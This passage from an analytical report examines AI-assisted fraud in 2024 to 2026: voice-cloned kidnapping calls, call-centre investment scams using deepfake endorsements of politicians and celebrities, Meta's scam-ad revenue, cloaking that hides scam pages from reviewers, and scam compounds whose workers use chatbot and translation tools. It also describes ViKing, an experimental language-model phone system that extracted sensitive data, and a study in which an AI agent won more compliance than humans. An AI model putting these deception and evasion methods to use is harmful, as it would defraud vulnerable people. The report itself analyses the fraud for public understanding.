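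A Colorado mother, Linda Roan, received a similar call in February 2025. A young woman sobbed that something awful had happened, and then a man came on the line and used the name of Roan's daughter, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Panicked Voice on the Phone Sounded Like Her Daughter. It Wasn’t* (2025). Roan lost $2,000. All three calls follow the same pattern, although nothing links them to the same criminals.

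None of these frauds needed more than a little speech in the relative's voice. Del Mastro heard a few sentences and the man told her not to speak, so a recording would have been enough. Crying also helps the fraudster, because people expect a frightened relative to sound different from usual. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice is similar in timbre to that of someone they know.

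Close relatives might still notice faults that strangers miss. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than real recordings or about the same, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Most detection studies use unfamiliar voices, so they may exaggerate how easily a clone would fool a parent. But the participants in these studies judged voices calmly at a computer, without being told that a cartel was holding their child. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research in which people complied with scam calls even after voicing suspicion, so noticing something odd may not protect the victim.

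The evidence that criminals used AI in these cases is about as weak as it was for the British energy firm in 2019. The parents recognised the voices, but the news reports mention no recording that an expert examined. Good Morning America described the use of AI in Del Mastro's case as suspected. A stranger who sobs convincingly might also fool a terrified parent. But a clone has become the easier explanation since 2019, because a fraudster now needs only a few seconds of the daughter's voice from social media and, at most, a modest subscription.

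Voice cloning meets the test of low unit cost, but the scam calls meet it only in part, because criminals still have to frighten and direct each victim personally. Someone spent five hours on the phone to take $5,400 from Del Mastro, or about $1,080 an hour, and around 30 hours to take $13,000 from Young, or about $430 an hour. These hourly figures exclude the time spent on calls that failed.

Figures on how often voice-cloning scams happen are hard to find. The FTC had no specific data on them in March 2025, according to Axios. In November 2026 the agency again warned families that callers posing as grandchildren may use cloned voices or fake video, demand secrecy and ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, according to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026). The warning shows that the agency takes the method seriously, but not how common it is.

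Automation could remove the remaining labour. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that connects a language model to a speech generator and a telephone line. In controlled tests, it obtained sensitive information from many participants. A gang with such a system could hold many conversations at once. The Washington and Bay Area calls show no sign of such automation. Young thought the man who directed him from bank to bank was a real person, unlike the voice of his daughter.

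## How fraud groups organised around fake endorsements, 2024 to 2026

Salespeople in groups that use fake endorsements talk only to people who respond to an advertisement. A fake kidnapping call, by contrast, occupies a criminal for hours and earns nothing if the parent hangs up.

The most detailed evidence of how these groups work comes from files leaked from two sets of call centres. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and its partners published their findings in March 2025. *Scam Empire*, by Qurium, a Swedish digital-security nonprofit that analysed the data, reports that the so-called Sapphire Network took at least $247 million from 27,000 people in 30 countries between 2021 and 2024, or about $9,100 each. A call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, with at least 85 employees, took $35 million from 6,000 people. OCCRP found no evidence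 that the two operations were connected, but they worked in much the same way.

### From advertisement to loss

The call centres leave advertising to affiliate marketers, independent businesses that bring in customers for a fee. They earn the fee for each person who deposits money, according to OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*. The marketers choose a country and a familiar face and pay a platform to show a clip with an AI-generated face and voice.

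The network-security company Infoblox and Confiant, which screens online advertising, described one such operation in a joint study in March 2026. Confiant calls it FaiKast and has followed it since May 2025. Its fake newsreaders address viewers in countries including France, Britain, Canada, Japan and Kazakhstan, speaking the local language and referring to local news.

A viewer who clicks reaches a fake news page. FaiKast copied the site of the Canadian broadcaster CBC News and added invented reader comments. Fraudsters can use generative AI to write such articles and make the pictures, and the two companies found signs that some mass-produce both. The page prompts the reader to sign up for a trading platform with a name like Pyravelon or Quantum AI, the brand Atherton groups under ID 1236. Because some people look up an investment before they give their details, fraudsters also plant fake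 reviews and articles for search engines and AI chatbots to find, according to Moneysmart's *An AI investment scam journey*, a guide from Australia's financial regulator.

Once the viewer submits a contact form, people take over most of the work. The marketer passes the details to a call centre, where a "conversion" agent phones the viewer to find out whether they understand finance and to get a small first deposit. Qurium's *The Milking* reports that one in 14 people who register makes this deposit. At that rate, the Sapphire Network would have needed about 380,000 completed forms to reach its 27,000 victims.

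The next day the victim hears from a "retention" agent, a more experienced fraudster who poses as a personal trading expert. The agent keeps track of the victim's hobbies, family and job, and many victims stay in contact for six months or more. The trading platform displays false profits, which persuade the victim to transfer larger sums. This takes no AI, since the operator can enter any figures on an ordinary website. When the victim asks for the money back, the staff find reasons to refuse. European Press Prize's *Scam empire* reports that they used false identities and forged paperwork and systematically prevented withdrawals.

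These stages are older than cheap deepfakes, and AI has changed the early ones far more than the later ones. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* described the same stages at the Milton Group, a Ukrainian operation that journalists exposed in 2020. Its victims also answered Facebook advertisements, made a small deposit, saw false profits and could not withdraw them. Its "retention" desk harassed some of them into taking out huge loans.

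The leaked accounts show that the Sapphire Network paid affiliate marketers at least $11 million in 12 months, according to Qurium (2025). If its victims were spread evenly over the four years, the network paid marketers about $1,600 per victim and took an average of about $9,100 from each. Making a clip costs very little by comparison. This mainly helps the marketers, who can try more faces and scripts for the same money.

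European police have treated the marketers as a separate business. In the second phase of an international operation, on 25 and 26 November 2025, they acted against companies and suspects behind fraudulent advertising campaigns on social media, according to Albanian Daily News' *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million*. Police had gone after other parts of the fraud in October. Riehle's *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* lists fake investment platforms and their call centres among the targets. These separate actions are good evidence of the division of labour that Atherton inferred from finished advertisements.

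### What Meta earned from scam advertisements

On 6 November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He based the report on internal company documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the article among the prize-winning work.

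Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate advertisements and that the company had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. The estimate also covers illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, with no separate figure for deepfakes, so it does not show what Meta earned from fake endorsements.

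A narrower internal estimate covers only "higher risk" scam advertisements, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. Meta's platforms showed users about 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, which works out to about $1.28 per thousand views. Both figures are rough, but even several times that price would be low for a fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim.

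Ad targeting can also steer scams towards the people most likely to fall for them. Meta's software chooses advertisements partly by predicting what will interest each user, and it counts a click as a sign of interest. If a retired man clicks on a clip of a finance minister recommending a trading platform, the software can't detect that the clip deceived him, so it shows him more investment advertisements, some of them from other fraudsters. According to Meta's own documents, users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. A marketer can therefore reach trusting people without having a list of them. Reuters gave no figure for how much a click increases exposure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

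Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. Below that threshold, it charged suspected fraudsters more. Meta auctions each ad space, and its "penalty bids" policy meant that a suspect had to offer more than an honest business to win. Stone said tests of the policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The policy probably deters the least profitable frauds most, since a group that makes thousands of dollars from a victim can afford a higher price.

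Meta's other rules were lenient too. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large advertisers could collect more than 500. In April 2025, Meta staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that existing policies would not have flagged it. Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

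Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of such content in 2025. A fall in reports does not necessarily mean a fall in fraud, because people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

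Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers suggests that it could reduce the problem when it tried. In December 2025, Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that scams and other banned content had made up about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China, which exceeded $18 billion in 2024. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

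### Cloaking and the 15,500 domains

Fraudsters also use cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to advertisement reviewers and the scam page to intended victims. Software on the fraudster's server checks each visitor's location, device and browser, and whether they came from the paid advertisement. A phone user in the right country who has just clicked the advertisement sees the false news story. A reviewer using a computer in a data centre might see a page about gardening. An investigator who follows up a victim's complaint may also find nothing wrong.

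Infoblox and Confiant studied fraudsters who used Keitaro, a commercial program that marketers normally use to compare advertisements and direct visitors to different pages. Over four months from 1 October 2025, the two companies found about 15,500 domains being used maliciously. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1486* (2026) describes them as part of an "AI-Themed Investment Scam Network", and Malwarebytes' *Massive AI investment scam network spans 15,500 domains* (2026) describes one large campaign.

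Both descriptions are wrong about what the number covers. Infoblox attributed the domains to many separate criminals, some of whom spread software that steals passwords and other data. Investment scams were the largest category, and only some of them had an AI element. The study therefore shows that thousands of fraudulent sites used the same kind of tool, but not that one organisation ran them.

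"AI" also meant different things in these scams. Some pages merely claimed that AI would trade on the customer's behalf, and one fraudster used this promise in place of a celebrity endorsement. Other pages had text, pictures or deepfake video made with AI. The cloaking relies on a list of rules about which visitor sees which page and doesn't need AI.

The study gives strong evidence of repetition. One fraudster registered families of similar names, such as lumitexaihub and lumitexaicloud, and reused the same material in several languages. The first part of the web address selected the version, with "br" for Brazil, "tr" for Turkey and "za" for South Africa. Losing one site does little to disrupt such an operator. Apliteni, which makes Keitaro, responded quickly when the researchers reported more than a hundred domains, and cancelled the accounts of over a dozen fraudsters and other criminals.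 But some criminals were using illegal copies of the program, which Apliteni could not simply switch off.

### Scam compounds and their software

Other fraudsters pose as attractive strangers, build relationships with their victims by text over weeks or months and then propose a fake investment. Criminals call this "pig butchering". Much of it comes from guarded compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and neighbouring countries, where gangs hold many of the workers against their will.

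Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, was one of those workers. Traffickers took him to the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar, where he posed online as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He told the Associated Press, the source for the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), that supervisors beat him for poor results. He paid 500,000 rupees ($5,300) for his release.

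Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month, according to Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). That is about 1,700 people a day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message.

Koorimannil worked with KT, a program that combines social media accounts, translation and chatbots in one window. Di Girolamo (2026) examined it in *Deceptive by Design* for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that researches conflict and crime. KT connects to 14 platforms and translates over 100 languages through services including ChatGPT and Google Translate. Its role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, suggests replies to fit a profession whose details the worker enters. Supervisors can have the conversations translated into Chinese to check on the worker.

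Workers in the Philippines used the 007TG suite, which went further in organising the work. Its program SCRM Champion handles messages on 15 platforms and drafts automatic replies. It also records each target's progress, as legitimate sales teams do with customers, so that one fraudster can pass a victim to another. A companion program, CloudSeven, takes random screenshots of workers' computers and reports on their behaviour. Di Girolamo found connections to more than 20 AI models in its code, but could not establish which, if any, the monitoring used.

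Di Girolamo worked from the programs' code, their advertising, a recruitment notice and interviews with scammers. These sources are good evidence of what the tools could do, but weaker evidence of how often workers used each feature. At least four scam networks linked to 007TG received $75 million or more, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), but nobody knows how much of it the software helped them take. 007TG announced in December 2025 that it was closing and blamed hackers.

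Workers also used ordinary chatbots. A gang held Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan, at the KK Park compound in Myanmar. He said he used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, some of which drew in people who had already lost money to fraud. His bosses beat workers who missed targets and shocked them with electric batons, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press that they had robust programmes against such abuse, and OpenAI banned three accounts after seeing the reporters' evidence.

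The compounds' main AI tools handled text, and "Ella" was a stranger, not a public figure, so none of this is evidence of fake endorsements. KT and 007TG are relevant to industrial fraud with AI, but they add little to Atherton's claim about deepfakes.

### The romance-scam ring in Taipei

The Taipei group whose 57 alleged members prosecutors charged in September 2026 combined specialised teams with a faked voice. The prosecutors allege that a married couple, surnamed Huang and Hsu, led it from 2022. Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) sets out the alleged steps:

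1. The lead-generation team created dating profiles with photographs of women, some of whom belonged to the group.
2. The new-customer team posed as these women and asked for help with a sales target. The victim bought fish oil or a power bank for NT$1,000 to NT$2,000 (about $30 to $60).
3. A "cultivation" team built a romance and asked for gifts such as phones and air purifiers.
4. Women from the public-relations team met victims for dates and collected cash and gifts.
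5. The returning-customer team asked for money for living expenses, medical bills and debts from cosmetic surgery.

The small purchase identified people who would pay, as the first deposit does in an investment scam. Members then discussed the victim's details and messages in a group chat and decided which team should take over, according to Taipei Times' *Taipei indicts 57 over romance scam*.

An engineer allegedly wrote software that let any member of the group take a call in the voice of the woman the victim would meet. The women were accomplices, not trusted people whose voices had been stolen. The ring's leaders also held monthly reviews and allegedly tortured members who missed their targets.

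Prosecutors allege losses averaging about NT$45,000 ($1,400) per victim. They have requested sentences of at least 25 years for Huang and 18 for Hsu, but no court has yet tested the allegations. The case fits the tests of repetition and division of labour well, but it fits the other two less well because dates in person take hours of somebody's time and tie the group to places its members can reach.

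### Huber's objection

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated several tools that fraud gangs buy. One, Editone, takes a victim's profile and an invented persona, drafts persuasive replies and can clone a voice. Another tracks each victim's stage in the fraud and sets workers daily targets. Huber stressed that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate attacks (Witts, 2026, *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*).

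Huber objected to the idea that AI itself commits the fraud, but he did not dismiss the threat from AI or deny that the gangs were industrial. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) reported from the same talk that the gangs were "aggressively industrializing" their scams. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) had earlier quoted him as calling the threat real and "not hype".

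The evidence from the compounds and call centres mostly supports him. Koorimannil had translation and suggested replies, but a gang still needed him at a desk. The Sapphire Network's agents spent months talking to their victims by phone. Even FaiKast, which automated much of its advertising, needed people to close the sale.

In some reported cases, however, AI did work otherwise done by people. Infoblox described a group that used deepfake news videos to reach older Americans, then had a chatbot screen them before sending them to a call centre, a job that conversion agents do in other groups. The Taipei Times reported that the engineer's program took over some conversations with victims, although Focus Taiwan described it only as an aid to members making calls. Trend Micro found a Russian speaker who used Google's Gemini to write posts for a cryptocurrency fraud's Telegram channel and another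 AI model to run its chatbot, work that might once have needed several people.

An experiment also suggests that the long conversations could be automated. *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Gilad Gressel and colleagues had people chat for a week with either a human or an AI agent, without knowing which. The AI agent got 46% to comply with a request, compared with 18% for the humans. The agent didn't have to collect large payments or keep victims from going to the police, but most of the work in a scam compound is building trust over text.

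Given Huber's point, "industrial" still fits, but it describes how the fraud is organised rather than how automated it is. A factory can depend on manual labour, and none of the four tests requires automation. The Sapphire Network had specialised staff, a repeated script and victims in 30 countries. Its advertising was cheap per viewer, although winning each paying victim was not. "Industrial" is a fair description of that organisation, but it is less clear that AI made it so, because the Milton Group used the same stages years earlier. Gangs in the compounds also keep costs low through violence, since they can pay captive workers little or nothing.

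Fraud gangs still seem to need human workers, although Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that fraud was moving towards a world without human scammers. Satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar between a crackdown in autumn 2025 and June 2026. Some may replace sites that closed, but gangs that no longer needed workers would have little reason to build them.

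## Politicians, journalists and business leaders in investment scams, 2025 to 2026

Call centres and share-tip groups need a steady supply of would-be investors, and a well-known face is one way to attract them. At least 12 of the 18 fakes Atherton cited in February use a public figure to sell an investment. The table adds two cases in which fraudsters took money in Elon Musk's name (incidents 1306 and 1328). A dash means Atherton's list of incidents gives no detail.

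| ID | Who the fraudsters faked | Date in the database | Where the fake ran | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1254 | A Thai PBS World newsreader and the chief executive of Miss Universe | June 2025 | – | – |
| 1255 | Thai PBS World newsreaders and business figures | August 2025 | Facebook | – |
| 1256 | Swedish finance figures | October 2025 | Meta's platforms | 500 million kronor, 5,000 people |
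| 1260 | Andrew Forrest, Australian businessman | January 2024 | Facebook | – |
| 1261 | Roger Cook, premier of Western Australia | November 2025 | YouTube | No known victim |
| 1271 | Kyriakos Pierrakakis, Greek finance minister | November 2025 | Facebook | – |
| 1276 | Elon Musk | October 2023 | – | CA$177,023, an Ottawa couple |
| 1288 | Guernsey's chief minister | August 2025 | – | – |
| 1289 | Robert Abela, prime minister of Malta | July 2025 | – | – |
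| 1290 | Maltese ministers, financial experts and media | October 2025 | Fake news sites | – |
| 1293 | Nikos Christodoulides, president of Cyprus | December 2025 | – | Thousands of euros |
| 1306 | Elon Musk | December 2025 | – | $45,000, a Florida couple |
| 1325 | Elon Musk and the television programme Dragons' Den | December 2025 | – | – |
| 1328 | Elon Musk | January 2026 | – | $50,000, an elderly American woman |

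The Forrest and Ottawa cases happened well over a year before the editors began adding this batch.

### Western Australia's premier on YouTube

On Friday 7 November 2025, a member of the public alerted Western Australia's consumer watchdog to a pop-up advertisement on YouTube in which the state's premier, Roger Cook, appeared to recommend an investment. The fake Cook claimed that people who put in A$400 (about US$260) were seeing average returns of about A$19,200 in their first month. In the script quoted in ABC's *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), he said the government had kept quiet until now because it was making sure the scheme was safe. A label on the video called the scheme "endorsed by the Government and open to everyone", according to Lane's *Roger Cook ‘very distressed’ to see himself used in AI deepfake video*.

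The watchdog, Consumer Protection, said the fraudsters had used AI to copy Cook's likeness and voice. Its commissioner, Trish Blake, pointed to unusual-looking hands and lips that moved out of time with the words. These flaws support the agency's conclusion, because badly dubbed real footage would have mistimed lips but not strange hands. Neither article mentions a forensic test.

Blake also said viewers might miss the flaws because a pop-up advertisement interrupts another programme and they cannot slow it down or replay it. This fits Atherton's argument that a fake only has to be plausible for long enough. Blake added that the best deepfakes were now impossible to recognise by eye, but the Cook video was not one of them. Cook thought anyone who looked closely could tell it was fake.

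The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1261* is based only on the ABC article and records a warning, with no known victim. It also lists the video as containing less than ten seconds of real footage, which appears to be a mistake. Blake told ABC only that fraudsters need no more than ten seconds of a person's video and voice to make a deepfake. Neither article reports how much they used for Cook.

Blake's agency, Consumer Protection WA, had already reported in *Celebrity fakes and crypto cons drive $30m loss to investment scams* (2025) that one Western Australian lost more than $10 million after seeing a fake video of a celebrity endorsement. The fraudsters first asked for a small payment and identity details to set up an account. They sent the victim some returns and gifts, then demanded ever larger sums for invented fees and taxes. The agency did not say whether AI had made the video.

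That victim accounted for about a third of the $30 million that 124 Western Australians reported losing to investment scams between the start of 2024 and August 2025. The other 123 lost an average of roughly $160,000. A single loss that large makes the total and the average poor guides to what a typical victim lost.

### The Swedish share tips

The largest loss in the table comes from Sweden. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256*, fraudsters used fabricated videos and profiles of finance figures, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder, on Meta's platforms throughout 2025. The entry holds four news reports, the earliest from the broadcaster TV4 on 24 October.

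The fraud was a "pump and dump". Fraudsters buy shares in a small, rarely traded company, in this case usually one listed on an American exchange. They place advertisements in the name of a well-known investor and direct anyone who responds to a closed chat group. The first tips there produce small gains, which build trust. The fraudsters then give a "hot" tip about the company they already hold shares in. The members' purchases push up the price, the fraudsters sell, and the price collapses.

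The method is much older than deepfakes. American brokers were selling cheap shares this way by telephone in the late 1980s, according to *Informationspåverkan, ekonomisk desinformation och Sveriges finansiella stabilitet*, a report by the Swedish government agency Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar. In Nordea's *Pump and dump scams where you're urged to buy low value shares*, the bank's fraud expert Amalia Krantz called it "nothing new" and said that it comes in waves.

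#### What an average loss of 100,000 kronor means

Dividing the loss by the number of victims gives

500,000,000 kronor ÷ 5,000 people = 100,000 kronor per person,

or about $10,500 at the database's exchange rate. Suppose that a fake video costs 10,000 kronor. This is an invented figure and a deliberately high one, since many of the tools are free or cost a few hundred kronor a month. One average victim would then pay for ten videos.

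If the fraudsters made 1,000 videos at 10,000 kronor each, they would spend 10 million kronor on production, or 2% of a total loss to victims of 500 million kronor. If the price fell to 100 kronor a video, that share would drop to 0.02%. A hundredfold fall in cost would therefore add less than two percentage points to the fraudsters' margin.

Finding victims costs far more than making the fakes. The Sapphire Network paid marketers about $1,600 per victim, or 18% of what it took from each. The low cost of fakes therefore doesn't explain why such a fraud is profitable, and a group with similar costs would gain more from a video that persuaded a few more people than from a cheaper one.

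The calculation is rough, partly because fraudsters do not receive everything that victims of a pump and dump lose. Other shareholders may also sell at the inflated price. If the fraudsters received half of the 500 million kronor, the 1,000 expensive videos would cost them 4% of what they received. A few very large losses may also have raised the average, as in Western Australia.

#### Whether deepfakes caused the whole loss

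Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) attributed the figure of 500 million kronor to Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator. The regulator's annual consumer protection report, *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026), estimates that about 5,000 Swedes lost more than 500 million kronor to pump-and-dump schemes in 2025. Its description of the schemes includes advertisements from fake accounts in the names of Swedish finance figures, but not deepfake videos. It also doesn't break down the loss by how people came to join the chat groups, so the estimate would include people who responded to a stolen photograph and a few lines of text.

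News reports described the role of AI differently. Omni wrote of AI-generated fake profiles. Sveriges Radio's *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025), a translation of a Swedish story, mentions fakes of prominent people in finance but no videos. *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025), from the broadcaster's English-language service, goes further and reports that the fraudsters used "deepfake scam ads". The AI Incident Database attributes the entire loss to such ads in the title of its entry.

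The Swedish sources are good evidence that fraudsters used AI to impersonate at least two well-known people, and that pump-and-dump schemes cost Swedes about 500 million kronor, but they don't support that title. How much of the loss began with a deepfake is unknown, so the 500 million is best read as an upper limit on losses from deepfakes. The calculation of production costs still holds if people who saw a deepfake lost about as much as the other victims.

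The estimate is also approximate. News reports in the autumn gave figures of 5,000 people and half a billion kronor for the year so far, and the following April the regulator gave the same figures for the whole year. Swedish police received only about 3,900 reports of investment fraud of any kind in 2025. Many of the 5,000 evidently did not go to the police, or the police classified their cases as something else.

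Sweden's central bank had to warn the public about fake videos of its governor, Erik Thedéen, that fraudsters used to lure people into a cryptocurrency scam, according to Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar. That was a separate scheme, and the pump-and-dump estimate does not include its losses.

Other countries have had share-tip frauds much like the Swedish one. New Zealand's financial regulator, the FMA (2025), described Facebook and Instagram advertisements that impersonated local business leaders and invited people to WhatsApp groups. The British regulator, the FCA, mentions AI more directly. Its *Pump and dump schemes* calls AI-generated videos of public figures a growing trend and warns that organisers use closed chat groups to make their offers seem exclusive.

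### Cyprus, Malta and other small markets

The Cypriot case, dated 6 December 2025 in the database, is the only one in the table with a reported loss from a fake of a head of government or minister. A purported deepfake of President Nikos Christodoulides reportedly cost citizens thousands of euros, and Atherton connects it to cryptocurrency fraud. If that was the total loss, the Cypriot victims together may have lost no more than the average Swedish victim, who lost 100,000 kronor (about €9,000).

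Malta has two entries, three months apart. In the first, from July 2025, a Ukrainian national reportedly used a deepfake of Prime Minister Robert Abela in a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at local residents. Its title is the only one in the table that includes a suspect's nationality, but it does not establish where the person worked or whether they worked alone.

The second Maltese case, from October, involved more people's identities. Fraudsters allegedly promoted something called NethertoxAGENT using fake news sites and deepfakes of ministers, financial experts and journalists. The combination resembles FaiKast's and gives a sceptical reader several apparent sources that agree.

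The Guernsey case from August 2025 was similar but smaller, using a purported deepfake of the island's chief minister alongside fake news articles. Guernsey has only about 65,000 people. If all of them saw the scam and one viewer in 50,000 paid, the invented rate used earlier for a celebrity advertisement, there would be about one victim.

Production costs matter more in a small market. A Swedish gang could spread the cost of an expensive video over thousands of victims, but a video of Guernsey's chief minister has to recover its cost from one or two. Hiring an impersonator and a film crew to reach 65,000 people would be a poor investment. An AI-generated clip that takes an afternoon and a cheap subscription is worth trying, because one loss on the Swedish scale would cover its cost many times over. Scams in small markets are therefore better evidence that AI has changed this kind of fraud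 than large losses are.

In Greece, fraudsters reportedly used a deepfake of the finance minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, in an investment scam on Facebook. Both Thai cases pair people from Thai PBS World, the English-language news service of a public broadcaster, with business figures. The newsreader makes the clip look like news and the business figure makes the investment look sound, even if neither is as famous as a prime minister.

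For most of these cases, the evidence that AI was involved is weaker than in Western Australia. In the database's titles, the videos are "purported" or "alleged" deepfakes. A denial from the minister's office can show that an endorsement is false, but not how somebody made it. The titles of the Thai, Greek, Guernsey and Maltese entries mention no losses, though some people may have paid without telling anyone.

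### Elon Musk in local settings

Fraudsters can use Musk's likeness almost anywhere because he is known worldwide and people associate him with new technology and cryptocurrency, so they adapt only the setting. In the Canadian case from December 2025, the videos impersonated Musk and Dragons' Den, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Which?'s *We exposed a global AI scam* reports that a British victim named Robert saw a deepfake Musk discussing an investment on a breakfast show.

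A woman in Markham, Ontario, identified only as Denise, saw a video of Musk on Facebook and transferred $250, according to the trading-news site BrokersView (2026). Two days later the fraudsters told her she had earned US$30. They sent forged documents that showed her investment growing, and she took out a second mortgage to invest hundreds of thousands more. When she tried to withdraw her money, they asked for taxes and fees, and she borrowed $500,000 from family and friends. She lost $1.7 million in all.

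BrokersView is a minor source, and nothing confirms that Denise is one of the victims in the database's Dragons' Den entry. But her account closely matches the one from Consumer Protection in Western Australia. In both, a small first payment was followed by an early gain and then demands for fees.

### What fraudsters repeat and what they change

All of these scams began by impersonating a well-known person. Most then sent victims to a fake trading platform, but the Swedish and New Zealand schemes sent them to chat groups and had them buy real shares.

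Share-tip scams are harder to notice than fake investment platforms. A bank may question a transfer to a fake platform because the money goes to a stranger, but someone who follows a share tip buys a genuine share through an ordinary broker, so the payment looks normal. The fraud becomes visible only when the share price collapses.

The cases that lead to fake platforms resemble each other most closely in the size of the first payment:

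- The fake Cook asked for A$400, about US$260.
- Callers for Quantum AI asked Which?'s investigators for £200 to £250, or roughly US$270 to US$330.
- Denise paid $250, which would be about US$180 if the report means Canadian dollars.

Such a sum is small enough for many people to risk without asking for advice. The similarity does not prove that one group ran all three schemes.

The promised returns vary more. The Cook advertisement offered an absurd 48 times the stake in a month. Denise's first reported gain was between 12% and 17% in two days, depending on which country's dollars she paid in. That rate is also impossible to sustain, but the gain looks small on a screen. The fraudsters seem to need a spectacular promise to get clicks on an advertisement people see for a few seconds, and a more believable one to get a second payment.

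Scammers also reuse the same excuses. They use a government label or a familiar programme to make the scheme seem genuine, and they explain why nobody has heard of it by claiming that officials have only just finished testing it. They then press people to act quickly, which leaves little time for further questions. Which? reported dozens of calls a day after signing up, from callers who insisted on an immediate investment.

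The first payment, the false gains and the demands for fees stay much the same from place to place, while the face, language, currency and setting change. The parts that change are the ones generative AI can replace most cheaply, which supports Atherton's idea of a reusable template with a local face.

### Cases added after February

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes several more investment scams that used politicians' likenesses, but some of them are older than the February finding. In the case with the largest reported loss, which the database dates to July 2025, a senior in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a cryptocurrency scam that used a purported deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister (ID 1532). A manipulated video of India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman (ID 1553), dates from June 2025, and one of Amarsaikhan Sainbuyan, a former deputy prime minister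 of Mongolia (ID 1525), dates from September 2025. These cases extend the pattern to more countries, but they are too old to show that it continued after February.

In another incident from the same batch, Wayne Luxon, of Somerset, reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance broadcaster, on Facebook (1509). The database dates the incident to 1 January 2020, which would be remarkably early for such a video and may be a placeholder.

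Portugal had a similar case in September 2025, which Atherton did not cite. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Portuguese Public Figures Used in Crypto Investment Scams* (2025), a machine-written summary, describes fake videos and audio of Prime Minister Luís Montenegro promoting cryptocurrency platforms on social media.

The newer cases suggest that fraudsters kept using the template and tried it in other places. In May 2026, a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a fake MrBeast promoting cryptocurrency (1485). In June, advertisements on Reddit reportedly combined deepfake news segments with copies of media sites to promote fake AI investment platforms (1526). Another entry describes faked confrontations between Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, and the politician Nigel Farage on the BBC's Question Time (1527). The aim may be the same as in a video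 of a minister speaking from a desk, but an argument on a current-affairs programme looks less like an advertisement.

In May 2026, purportedly AI-generated videos impersonated Ghana's president, John Mahama, to ask for money and personal data (1579). The incident's title does not mention an investment, so the case is evidence that fraudsters find presidents' faces useful, but it should not count as another example of the trading-platform scam.

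In May 2026, OECD's *AI-Generated Scams Cause Surge in Investment Fraud in Ireland* (2026) described AI-generated advertisements in which public figures promoted bogus state-backed schemes, much as the fake Cook had done in Western Australia. The summary, which is also machine-written, links the advertisements to more than €20 million in losses. The same sentence mentions a 20% rise in investment fraud, so the €20 million may include frauds that used no AI, as in Sweden.

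A month later, a purported deepfake of the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, promoted Quantum AI (1549). Fraudsters had paired the same brand with Forrest's face in January 2024, and the callers in the Which? investigation used it too. On 17 August 2026, Finansinspektionen (2026) warned Swedes about people claiming to represent it. Fraudsters have kept using the name despite years of public warnings in several countries, which suggests that enough victims either never look it up or find the favourable reviews that fraudsters plant. But anyone can use the name, and none of these sources identifies who was behind the fake Forrest, the fake Martin or the Swedish offers.

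## Doctors in advertisements for creams and cures, 2025 to 2026

Some fraudsters use fake endorsements to sell creams, supplements and supposed cures. The supposed endorser is often a doctor, whereas in an investment scam it might be a finance minister. Only three of the 18 fakes Atherton cited in February promoted a health product, but fact-checkers and medical bodies documented many more in 2025 and 2026.

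### A cream for lipedema

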